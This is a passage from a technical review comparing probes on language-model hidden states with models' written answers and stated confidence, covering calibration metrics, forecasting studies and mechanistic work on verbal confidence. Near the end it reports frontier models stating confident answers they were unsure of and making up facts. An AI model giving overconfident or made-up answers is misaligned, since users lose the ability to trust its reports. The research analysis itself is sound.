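Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, built such cases. They gave four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters requests like those people make to AI assistants. Each request needed three labels: whether it requires outside information, whether it requires calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something, as a booking does. The probes learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models wrote their labels using definitions and four examples. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B and its probe got all three labels right on 920 test requests.

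| | Written labels right | Written labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 64.4% | 29.6% |
| Probe wrong | 3.6% | 2.4% |

The probe was right on 94.0% of requests and the written labels on 68.0%. The table also shows that the written labels were rarely right where the probe failed. If only the probe had been right on 40% of requests and only the written labels on 14%, the difference in accuracy would still have been 26 points, but combining the two methods would have been worthwhile because each would often have been right where the other was wrong.

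With the same 1,600 labels, the best word-based classifier got 86.0% of requests right. A classifier that used a separate text-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, got 84.1%. So a classifier with no access to Llama's hidden states could recover 18 of the 26 points.

Choo and colleagues then wrote 220 requests with misleading words. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and the question is how many it lists. The title suggests a search of live inventory, but the answer is in the request. The probe's accuracy dropped to 60.5%, while the three baselines fell to between 35.9% and 38.6%. The probe's lead over the best baseline grew from 8 points to 22. The hidden states evidently contain something beyond the word patterns that the baselines use, although the misleading words affected the probe too.

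A researcher can also test a probe by removing the information needed for the answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. In one comparison, a probe had an AUROC of 0.96 with the full prompt and 0.82 after they deleted the premises. Many false conclusions were recognisable on their own, often because they contained a negation. When a false conclusion only swapped the roles of two things, as in "A checks B" for "B checks A", the AUROC was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them, so in those cases the probe did depend on the relation between premises and conclusion.

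### Hidden states from a different model

A text-embedding model or a second language model is a harder baseline to beat than word counts because it also captures meaning. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They kept the labels fixed and took the hidden states from either that model or another one. The three language models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

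On the full test sets, the model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe that detected hard questions would do well for either model. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions that only one of the two models got right. On these, a model's own hidden states did about 5% better for factual questions but still had no advantage for mathematics.

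This baseline separates information specific to one model from information that several models share. A tie on a county's unemployment rate would not count against the first model, because both models may have learned about the county from similar text.

### Giving the written answer the same labels

So far, models have been given few or no labelled examples for their written answers. In the clinical study, the model had eight examples, while the probe had 14,425. Tayebi Arasteh accepts that better prompts or light fine-tuning might narrow the gap. In the number comparisons by Yuchi and colleagues, fine-tuning the model on the probes' labels did narrow it.

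Sometimes a single correction is enough. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 of the logic questions that Villuri and colleagues used in their main test, half of which should have had the answer "no". Yet its token scores did distinguish the two kinds. Let the margin be

margin = score of "YES" − score of "NO"

The model answers "yes" whenever the margin is above zero, and it was above zero every time. But the margin was usually larger for valid conclusions, and its AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.96 for the probe. The researchers used labelled questions to find a better threshold, about 2.9, and tested it on types of argument they had not used to find it. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly by moving the margins down until they were centred on zero. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the AUROCs were 0.980 for the margin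 and 0.989 for the probe, so the hidden states added almost nothing to the margin.

A new threshold, like any recalibration, would not fix the written clinical grades, because their order was almost unrelated to the truth. But those grades came from greedy decoding. The probabilities of the four grade words might still have ranked the claims, just as the margin ranked conclusions even when the model always answered "yes". Until someone measures those probabilities, the clinical results show only a gap between the probe and the written grades. The gap between the probe and the full output, including its probabilities, may be smaller.

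### New topics and datasets

A probe that has learned the vocabulary of one dataset should fail on another. Tayebi Arasteh trained probes on claims from two grading frameworks and tested them on a third. The median AUROC was 52.0, no better than the 53.1 from shuffled labels. On medical topics left out of training, the median was 58.0, but the results ranged from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100.0 for cardiovascular disease. The highest scores were on topics whose claims came from a single source, which the probe could detect without using any evidence.

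A probe's success on a new dataset is good evidence that it doesn't rely narrowly on wording, but failure can have more than one explanation. The frameworks grade different things. Trialstreamer scores single trials, while another framework grades national recommendations for preventive care. Holding out Trialstreamer also left fewer than 750 graded claims for training, so a model could represent evidence strength in a form that these probes had too little data to find. The result still rules out using this probe on a new framework without new labels.

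### Changing the hidden state

None of the tests above can show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Belinkov stresses that researchers train the language model and the probe separately, so a successful probe establishes only a correlation. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden state and see how the output changes, and the results of such experiments conflict. In one study that Belinkov reviews, using a probe to adjust hidden states improved a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. In another, researchers removed the information that probes had found, and the model's predictions did not necessarily get much worse.

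Tayebi Arasteh steered six models along the direction for evidence grade and measured how certain their statements became. The effect was larger than that of steering along random directions in only three models. This does not support the idea that the models use the evidence-grade direction, but the experiment did not measure the written grade, so it could have missed an effect on the grade itself.

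A researcher also has to know what a direction represents. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes one probe for the correct option and another for the option the model will choose. The second probe was more accurate, often above 90%. A hidden state can therefore contain both the right answer and the model's wrong answer, and a direction fitted to true values may play no part in the model's choice.

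### A definition of hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea that models know more than they write into a formal test. They start with a question and a set of possible answers, some correct and some incorrect. A score, whether from the model's output or from its hidden states, ranks the answers. Knowledge of the question, relative to that score, is

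K = pairs with the correct answer ranked higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score has a higher average K than *every* score based on the model's output, by more than chance would explain.

One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B's candidate answers included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them put three of the eight pairs in the right order, so K was 0.375. When the researchers asked the model whether each answer was right and ranked the answers by the probability of "True", K was 0.625. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly.

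They repeated this for about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, sampling 1,000 answers per question. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best output score's, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. The gain in accuracy was smaller. Picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score gave 23.7% correct answers, compared with 22.3% for the most probable answer and 21.2% for greedy decoding.

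The definition requires a comparison with every possible output score, but the experiment compared only three. None of the three was trained on labels, while the probe was trained on a separate set of about 2,000 questions, so a trained combination of output scores might have closed some of the gap.

Villuri and colleagues reply that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the token scores. Their evidence is strong for the logic task, but in *Inside-Out* the probe clearly beat the "True" probability, which is also an output score, much like their margin. Changing the threshold cannot close that gap, because K depends only on how the scores rank the answers. The results may differ because a logic question contains everything needed to answer it, while the questions in *Inside-Out* are about obscure facts such as record labels and spouses.

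Their second criticism is that a probe may detect what a wrong answer looks like. When models had to write their own conclusions, ten visible features, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden states did. Short names leave less room for such cues. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. If so, a probe that detects recall would appear to detect truth until the model confidently recalled something false.

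### Comparing five readouts

For ratings and estimates, the same principle means comparing the probe with the best available alternative. In an invented example, a language model rates the severity of 1,000 accident reports from 0 to 9, and safety inspectors rate them too. The researcher trains a probe and a word-based model on another 200 rated reports, and also puts those 200 in the prompt as examples.

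| Readout | Labelled reports | Spearman correlation with inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Written digit | 0 | 0.48 |
| Digit probabilities | 0 | 0.56 |
| Written digit, with examples in the prompt | 200 | 0.62 |
| Word-based model | 200 | 0.68 |
| Probe | 200 | 0.74 |

The raw gap between the probe and the written digit is 0.26. The probe's lead falls to 0.18 against the digit probabilities, 0.12 against written digits with the same labels, and 0.06 against the word-based model. Most of the probe's advantage was therefore available without the model's hidden states, so reporting only the raw gap would exaggerate how much more the model encoded about severity than it wrote.

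The differences do not support splitting the 0.26 into a share for the labels, a share for the words and a remainder that belongs to the model, because correlations are not additive and the improvements overlap. Reading the digit probabilities after the 200 examples might give 0.64 or 0.72, and we would have to run the test to find out. The 0.06 lead does not measure how much hidden states add to words, since the probe may miss some useful words and pick up other information instead. A model trained on both might reach 0.80, in which case hidden states would add 0.12. With 100 test reports instead of 1,000, the standard error of each correlation would be roughly 0.05, and a lead of 0.06 could easily be chance.

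### Practical value without hidden knowledge

Someone who needs missing county statistics may not care whether the model's hidden states already contained them. If a few dozen labels are enough, as Buckmann and colleagues found, and the probe gives better estimates than any alternative with the same resources, it is worth using even if much of its accuracy comes from the labels.

The strength of this reply depends on the alternatives to a probe. Tayebi Arasteh trained a second probe to flag claims with low or very low grades, and its median AUROC was 69.2. Its median accuracy was 70.6%, slightly below the 72.9% that comes from flagging every claim, so it is useful for choosing which claims to check first. But according to the study, a plain text classifier would do this about as well, and it needs no access to a model's activations. The case for a probe is stronger for county statistics,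 because a prompt such as "Orange County, California" gives a word-based model very little information, particularly if its training data included no other county in the same state.

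## Stated confidence compared with confidence read from the hidden state

A researcher with a few hundred labelled answers can recalibrate the model's stated confidence instead of using a probe on the hidden state, for example by replacing 90% with 70% if answers at that level are right 70% of the time. As with other stated numbers, this corrects the scale but not how the answers rank by confidence.

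### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence, find the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average these differences in proportion to the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

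Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both.

A model can have a perfect ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it is right on 37% of questions and gives every answer a confidence of 0.37. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every right answer ties with every wrong one. A second model with the same accuracy gives right answers a confidence of 0.99 and wrong ones 0.98. Its AUROC is 1 and its ECE is about 0.61. The Brier score penalises both faults. It is 0.23 for the first model and 0.61 for the second, and would be zero for a model that gave right answers 1 and wrong ones 0.

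The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an answer has a chance q of being right, the expected score for stating p is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part is the same whatever the model states, so the best choice is p = q.

ECE depends on where the bins begin and end, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues point out in *ConfidenceBench* (2026). Suppose half the answers have a confidence of 0.72 and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have 0.78 and are right 70% of the time. A single bin from 0.7 to 0.8 gives an ECE of zero because the errors cancel, but splitting it at 0.75 gives 0.08.

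### The chance for an answer and the chance for a question

The chance q can refer to one particular answer or to the question. Suppose a model samples its answers and gets a question right 60 times out of 100. Before it answers, the ideal confidence is 0.6. Once it has written an answer, that answer is either right or wrong, so the ideal confidence is 1 or 0. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call the first target capability calibration and the second response calibration. Writing μ for the model's chance of answering a question correctly, they show that

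question-level Brier score = expected answer-level Brier score − average of μ(1 − μ)

In the example, a confidence of 0.6 has an expected answer-level score of 0.24. That 0.24 comes entirely from randomness in sampling, so the question-level score is zero.

A user who has one answer needs the answer-level chance, but someone deciding how many answers to sample needs the question-level chance, μ. The probability that at least one of k answers is right is 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ, so when μ is 0.6, at least one of four answers is right 97% of the time. Yang and colleagues tested such predictions for Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. They compared a probe trained on question-level accuracy with a perfect answer-level score, which assigned each question 1 or 0 according to whether one sampled answer was right. For 64 attempts, the mean squared error was 0.013 for the probe and 0.154 for the perfect answer-level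 score.

A probe at the end of the question can only estimate the chance that the model will answer the question correctly, since every sampled answer starts from the same hidden state. If the model states its confidence after answering, the number can also reflect what it wrote. Comparing the two may therefore mean comparing an estimate for the question with an estimate for one particular answer.

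### Early studies of stated confidence

Yang and colleagues adapt two ways of asking for confidence, both from 2022. Kadavath and colleagues asked a model whether an answer was right and took the probability of its reply, while Lin and colleagues had models state their uncertainty in words. ffrench-Constant and colleagues summarise this work as showing that models can express calibrated confidence when prompted suitably. Tian and colleagues (2023) and Xiong and colleagues (2024) then showed that asking for a probability gives useful estimates even from closed models. However, Xiong and colleagues found that the numbers were often too high, although more capable models tended to do better.

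### A forecaster with the right order and the wrong scale

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared a model's stated confidence with the confidence that probes read from its hidden state. The model forecasts news events, such as where a rapper's first court hearing will take place. The researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and at Eternis, which built the model by training Qwen3-8B further in forecasting. The prompt usually includes five news articles. The model has to give its reasoning, a short answer and a probability that the answer is right, and the prompt includes a notice that the Brier score will determine its reward. Another language model judges whether the answer matches what happened.

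The forecaster stated a confidence of about 50% on average and was right about 37% of the time. Both figures changed little until the sampling temperature passed 1.6, but the answers varied more as the temperature rose. At a temperature of 0.2, 66% of a question's answers matched its most common answer, compared with 30% at 2.0.

The researchers trained probes to predict whether an answer would be correct. Some probes averaged the hidden states over all the tokens so far, either equally or with learned weights. Others, called covariance probes, measured how pairs of learned features varied together across the text. The researchers tried each kind at all 36 layers and at seven points in the reasoning, and chose a covariance probe at layer 21, at the end of the reasoning. They chose it using the same 3,020 test answers that they used for the comparison, which probably makes the probe look slightly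 better than it is.

| Test questions | Measure | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test set | AUROC | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| Main test set | ECE | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| Sky Sports | ECE | 0.089 | 0.064 |
| Al Jazeera | ECE | 0.178 | 0.140 |

On the main test set, the probe was no better than the stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its ECE was less than half as large. The stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 0.5 and too high above it. Answers with a stated confidence of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at about 0.75 were right 44% of the time.

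A correction of the written numbers could fix this. Imagine that these two groups are equally large and make up the whole test:

| Stated confidence | Share right | Corrected confidence | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.263 | 0.210 |
| 0.75 | 44% | 0.44 | 0.343 | 0.246 |

The correction uses nothing from inside the model, yet it reduces the ECE from 0.27, the average of 0.23 and 0.31, to zero. The AUROC stays the same because 0.70 is still above 0.44.

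In practice, the corrected values would be estimated from a separate set of labelled answers, so they would not be exact. With 100 labelled answers with a confidence of 0.93, the standard error of the 70% accuracy is about 5 percentage points. A common correction method is isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. It can lower the high values and leave the low ones unchanged, which is the correction this forecaster needs.

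Sarfati and colleagues did not try this correction on the forecasts. They trained their probe on labelled answers to about 52,000 questions but left the stated confidence uncorrected. The labels alone could therefore explain much, perhaps all, of the probe's advantage in ECE. The researchers conclude that the model's overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". The equal AUROCs fit that description, but they do not show that the hidden state holds more information about which answers are right. The two scores may still be wrong about different answers, in which case combining them would help.

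A correction fitted to one kind of question may fail on another. On the Al Jazeera questions, the AUROC of the stated confidence fell to 0.587, so rescaling it would not have made it very informative. The probe's calibration also worsened, with an ECE of 0.140, which is higher than the ECE of the uncorrected stated confidence on the main test set.

### What the forecaster's confidence responds to

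Much of the probe's signal was present before the reasoning began. Probes at the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76. At that point all ten answers to a question share one hidden state, so they get the same score. The early probe must have been separating easy questions from hard ones, and the later probe seems to have added little about which answers to a given question were right.

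The forecaster was right 86–94% of the time when the news articles mentioned the answer and 26–33% of the time when they did not. A classifier that used the words of the prompt to detect whether the answer was mentioned might predict success fairly well without hidden states, but Sarfati and colleagues do not report a baseline of this kind.

The stated confidence also depended little on the reasoning. The researchers made a larger version of the forecaster, with 32 billion parameters, answer without reasoning first. On the main test set, its confidence had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the confidence it gave after reasoning. The two answers matched on 67% of questions, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

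The researchers then trained a classifier to decide when the model could skip its reasoning, based on how widely the probabilities were spread over possible answers. This saved 30–47% of the tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy. Stated confidence was a worse guide because it reflected how hard a question was rather than whether reasoning would change the answer.

In another experiment on the 8-billion model, they removed a news article from the prompt or added a false one. Across 1,792 such changes, the probe's score and the stated confidence moved in the same direction 84% of the time, and the sizes of their movements had a correlation of 0.57. Even where its scale is wrong, stated confidence therefore responds to much of the same evidence as the probe.

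### Models whose probes also rank answers better

The results were different for two open models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, which had no special training in forecasting. Sarfati and colleagues trained each probe on 11,835 answers and tested it on 2,960:

| Model | AUROC: stated | AUROC: probe | ECE: stated | ECE: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
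| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

Rescaling the stated confidence could reduce its ECE but could not raise its AUROC from 0.691 to 0.783, because the stated numbers have lost part of the ranking and rescaling cannot restore it.

Some of the probes' lead over stated confidence might come from text the model had already written. The probes read the reasoning up to the final answer, and GLM-4.7-Flash had often drafted its answer by then. After the researchers removed those cases, only 423 usable ones remained, and the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.055 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111). For GLM-4.5-Air, they removed answers whose reasoning already mentioned a probability. The lead on the remaining 1,747 was 0.110 (0.069 to 0.149), so the evidence that the probe discriminates better is much firmer for that model. With random labels, the probes scored close to chance, and reasoning length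 did not explain the GLM-4.5-Air result.

### Giving stated confidence the same labels

The researchers did recalibrate the alternatives in a separate test on mathematics. They used the original Qwen3-8B and a copy trained to give calibrated confidence as well as correct answers. They trained the probes on 3,999 problems and tested on 145 from other competitions, with four answers to each. The probe read the hidden state just before the final answer.

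| Model | Measure | Probe | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | AUROC | 0.894 | 0.752 |
| Original | ECE | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| Trained for calibration | AUROC | 0.929 | 0.865 |
| Trained for calibration | ECE | 0.143 | 0.125 |

The original model did not state a confidence in this test, so its probe was compared only with the probabilities of the response tokens. For the model trained for calibration, stated confidence had the lowest ECE after isotonic regression. The paper gives its advantage as 0.040, but the two values in the table differ by only 0.018. Recalibrated stated confidence could also have a lower ECE than the probe on problems similar to those in the probe's training set.

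The probe for this model ranked answers very well but had a high ECE. Its training problems were probably easier than the competition problems, so it may have learned a confidence scale that was too high for the test. Confidence read from a probe can need recalibration as much as stated confidence does.

Yang and colleagues made the comparison that is missing from the forecasting tests. They asked three open models for the chance that they could answer a question, then sampled 100 answers to estimate the true chance. They used labelled training questions both to recalibrate the stated confidence and to train a probe on the hidden state at the end of the question. The table shows question-level Brier scores for some of their seven datasets:

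| Model and dataset | Stated confidence | Recalibrated | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, trivia | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.110 |
| Olmo-3-7B, mathematics | 0.063 | 0.050 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B, trivia | 0.246 | 0.166 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3-8B, hard factual questions | 0.467 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| gpt-oss-20b, trivia | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.103 |
| gpt-oss-20b, mathematics | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

For Qwen3-8B on trivia, recalibration alone achieved about 60% of the probe's improvement. A small model rarely gets hard factual questions right, so lowering every confidence to near zero gives a good score without identifying the few it can answer. This probably explains the fall from 0.467 to 0.027 on those questions.

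The probe outperformed recalibrated stated confidence on all seven datasets for Olmo and on five for Qwen3-8B. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe did worse on six and tied on one, and even the model's uncorrected stated confidence outperformed it on five. The gap between the probe and stated confidence therefore depends heavily on the model, even among models of 20 billion parameters or fewer. The probe's remaining advantage for gpt-oss-20b is that it takes less computation than writing a single token.

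### Confidence in leading closed models

For closed models, outside researchers can only check stated confidence against results. In *ConfidenceBench*, 15 closed models answered 200 multiple-choice questions three times each. A quarter of the questions, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, could be answered only by someone who had been there. Guessing at random with a confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875.

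Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating their confidence honestly. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but scored 0.121 at high effort. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these differences don't reflect calibration alone.

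Results for the same model vary between tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two best models in *ConfidenceBench*, but on most of Dai and Wang's questions it gave its confidence as 100 out of 100, and it was wrong on about a fifth of those. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a test of reasoning about proofs in which no model was well calibrated. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had the lowest ECE, 0.12, but at their highest confidence levels GPT-5.2 was off by 0.008 and Gemini 3.1 by 0.12.

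In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol was much more overconfident than Claude Fable 5. It stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and slightly overconfident when it was buried. Almost all of GPT-5.6-sol's answers had a stated confidence between 90% and 100%. Recalibration could lower this to about 82%, but most answers would still have nearly the same confidence, so it would do little to show which ones to check.

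The largest error comes from a test on unsolved mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave a probability for each and then attempted them. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because they were already solved or badly stated. The model settled 9 of the remaining 87.

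| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The stated chances averaged 61.7%, but the success rate was 10.3%. Because the stated chances were too high in every row, the ECE of 0.513 is the difference between these two figures, apart from rounding. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by giving 50% each time.

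The model's stated confidence was still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.10, and the true uncertainty is larger because several of the solved problems shared a method. The selection of problems also made overconfidence likely, since selecting problems that a model rates above 50% tends to pick out its overestimates. The error could be smaller on problems chosen by someone else.

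Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a related problem, describing "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but made up facts slightly more often. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. That result concerns when a model answers, which can change even if its stated probabilities do not.

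### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests suggest that systems built on language models can now produce good probabilities. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared models with people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, while the models keep improving. Good Judgment has a stake in the question because it sells forecasts by such people.

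The forecasting platform Metaculus has people and bots forecast the same events over the same period. Its own bots get a summary of the news and write down the time left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each outcome could come about, then give a probability between 0 and 100%. In spring 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, down from 20.03 points a year earlier. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points the following season, a statistical tie (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

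These scores do not show that a single model's stated confidence is calibrated. The team's forecast on a yes/no question is the median of its members' forecasts, which reduces the effect of one bot's extreme answer. Many bots combine several forecasts of their own. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bot makers also recalibrate the result and limit how high or low the probability can go. These corrections do not require access to the hidden state.

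## How stated confidence is produced inside the model

Recalibration corrects a model's stated confidence but doesn't explain how the model produced it. Two studies of open models trace that process and seem to disagree. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that stated confidence comes from a self-evaluation that the model makes before anyone asks for a rating. Miao and Ungar (2026) conclude in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that the hidden states contain a good estimate of the model's accuracy, but that the model does not use it when stating its confidence.

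### The line break after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. Their prompt shows a trivia question and the model's earlier answer, then a line break, then instructions to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ends with a colon, after which the model writes its choice. Gemma answered 77.4% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71.

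The experiments focus on two tokens, the line break after the answer and the final colon. The hidden state at the line break cannot reflect the request for a rating, which comes later in the prompt. If the model worked out its confidence only on request, the line break would hold no confidence signal for the experiments to change. The token just after the line break serves as a control.

In the steering experiment, the researchers took 25 answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance", all of them correct. They subtracted the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first. Adding the difference to the hidden state at the line break raised the model's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. Neither change had an effect at the control token or at the position from which the model began its answer.

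Patching tests whether one position holds enough information to restore a rating. The researchers first replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which reduced the model's confidence to the lowest level. They then restored the original hidden state at one position and one layer. Restoring it at the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the control token recovered none. Restoring it at the colon recovered nearly all of the lost confidence in late layers, as expected, because the model computes its rating from that position.

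Noising tests whether a position is necessary for producing the confidence rating. The researchers replaced the hidden state at a position with an average over high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Doing this at the line break or the colon partly disrupted the ratings, but doing it at the control token did not.

The researchers also swapped the line break's hidden state between questions to test whether it represents confidence or only the content of the answer. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of the low-confidence question, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect.

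In all four experiments, the line break mattered at earlier layers than the colon:

| Experiment | Strongest effect at the line break | Strongest effect at the colon |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Layers 21–25 | Layers 30–35 |
| Patching | Layer 25 | After layer 30 |
| Noising | Layer 25 | After layer 30 |
| Swapping | Layer 26 | Later than at the line break |

To trace the route between the two, the researchers blocked attention from one position to another, across 12 layers at a time. They used a shorter prompt that asks for a rating from 0 to 9 and has few tokens between the line break and the colon.

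| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with the strongest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Colon reading the question and answer | About 10%, the same as for the control token | None |
| Colon reading the line break | About 21% | 30–36 |
| Line break reading the answer | About 20% | 22–28 |

The confidence signal therefore passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon, but this is not its only route. In the longer prompt, stopping the colon from attending to the line break had no effect, probably because the signal could also pass through the more than one hundred tokens between them. Hiding the answer's last token from all later positions in that prompt changed 50% of ratings, and hiding it from all of them except the line break changed 20%.

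The line break had a similar role with a 0–100 scale, on two other sets of questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, patching and swapping at the line break also worked, but noising did not. The reasoning text held much of the same information, so the model could do without the line break.

These experiments are good evidence that the model evaluates an answer before it reaches the request for a rating. The evidence that it does so while generating the answer is weaker. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the hidden state at the line break is the same in the experiments as when the model first answered, but that is true only if all the earlier text is the same. The original prompt began with the confidence instructions, whereas the experiments' prompt began by announcing an answer the model had given before.

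### What the confidence signal contains

The model's stated confidence reflects much more than the probabilities of its answer's tokens. Kumaran and colleagues summarised those probabilities in six ways, such as their average and their lowest value. Together the six summaries explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Adding the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%.

The 38% figure comes from layer 40, well after the layers where changing the line break affected the rating, so some of this information may play no part in the rating. The figure also measures how well the hidden state predicts what the model will write, not whether the answer is right. Even with any additional information the rating uses, it predicted correctness slightly less well than the average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

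### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times and used the share of right answers as its accuracy on that question. One probe predicted this accuracy from the hidden state at the end of a prompt that asked only for an answer. Another predicted stated confidence from a prompt that asked the model to rate its chance of solving the problem without solving it. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on test questions.

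They then compared the directions of the two probes, a and b, by their cosine:

cosine = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they match, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer, which Miao and Ungar take to mean that the model represents accuracy and confidence separately.

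However, a cosine this low is normal for unrelated directions. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is typically about 1/√d. Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, so the typical value is 0.017. The highest of 28 random cosines, one for each of the model's layers, would usually be about 0.034. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reviews a similar objection to earlier work, that even random concepts become nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces. A cosine below 0.04 rules out close alignment, but it doesn't show that the model keeps the two signals separate.

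Two probes with a low cosine can still give correlated scores. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. If one probe reads the first coordinate and the other the second, their cosine is 0 but their scores have a correlation of 0.9. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that two perpendicular directions can even have perfectly correlated activations.

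The correlation between two probes' scores depends on Σ, the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how their coordinates vary together:

score correlation = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses this formula to compare probes for truthfulness. The formula explained 98% of the variation in how well the probes worked outside the domain they were trained on, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

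Miao and Ungar's appendix contains something close to this measurement. They found several directions for each quantity and looked for the combinations whose scores were most strongly correlated. The correlation was between 0.23 and 0.36 at most layers, and the highest was 0.40. In another test, the directions for one quantity explained no more than 5.6% of the variation in the other. These results are much better evidence of a weak relation than the cosine is.

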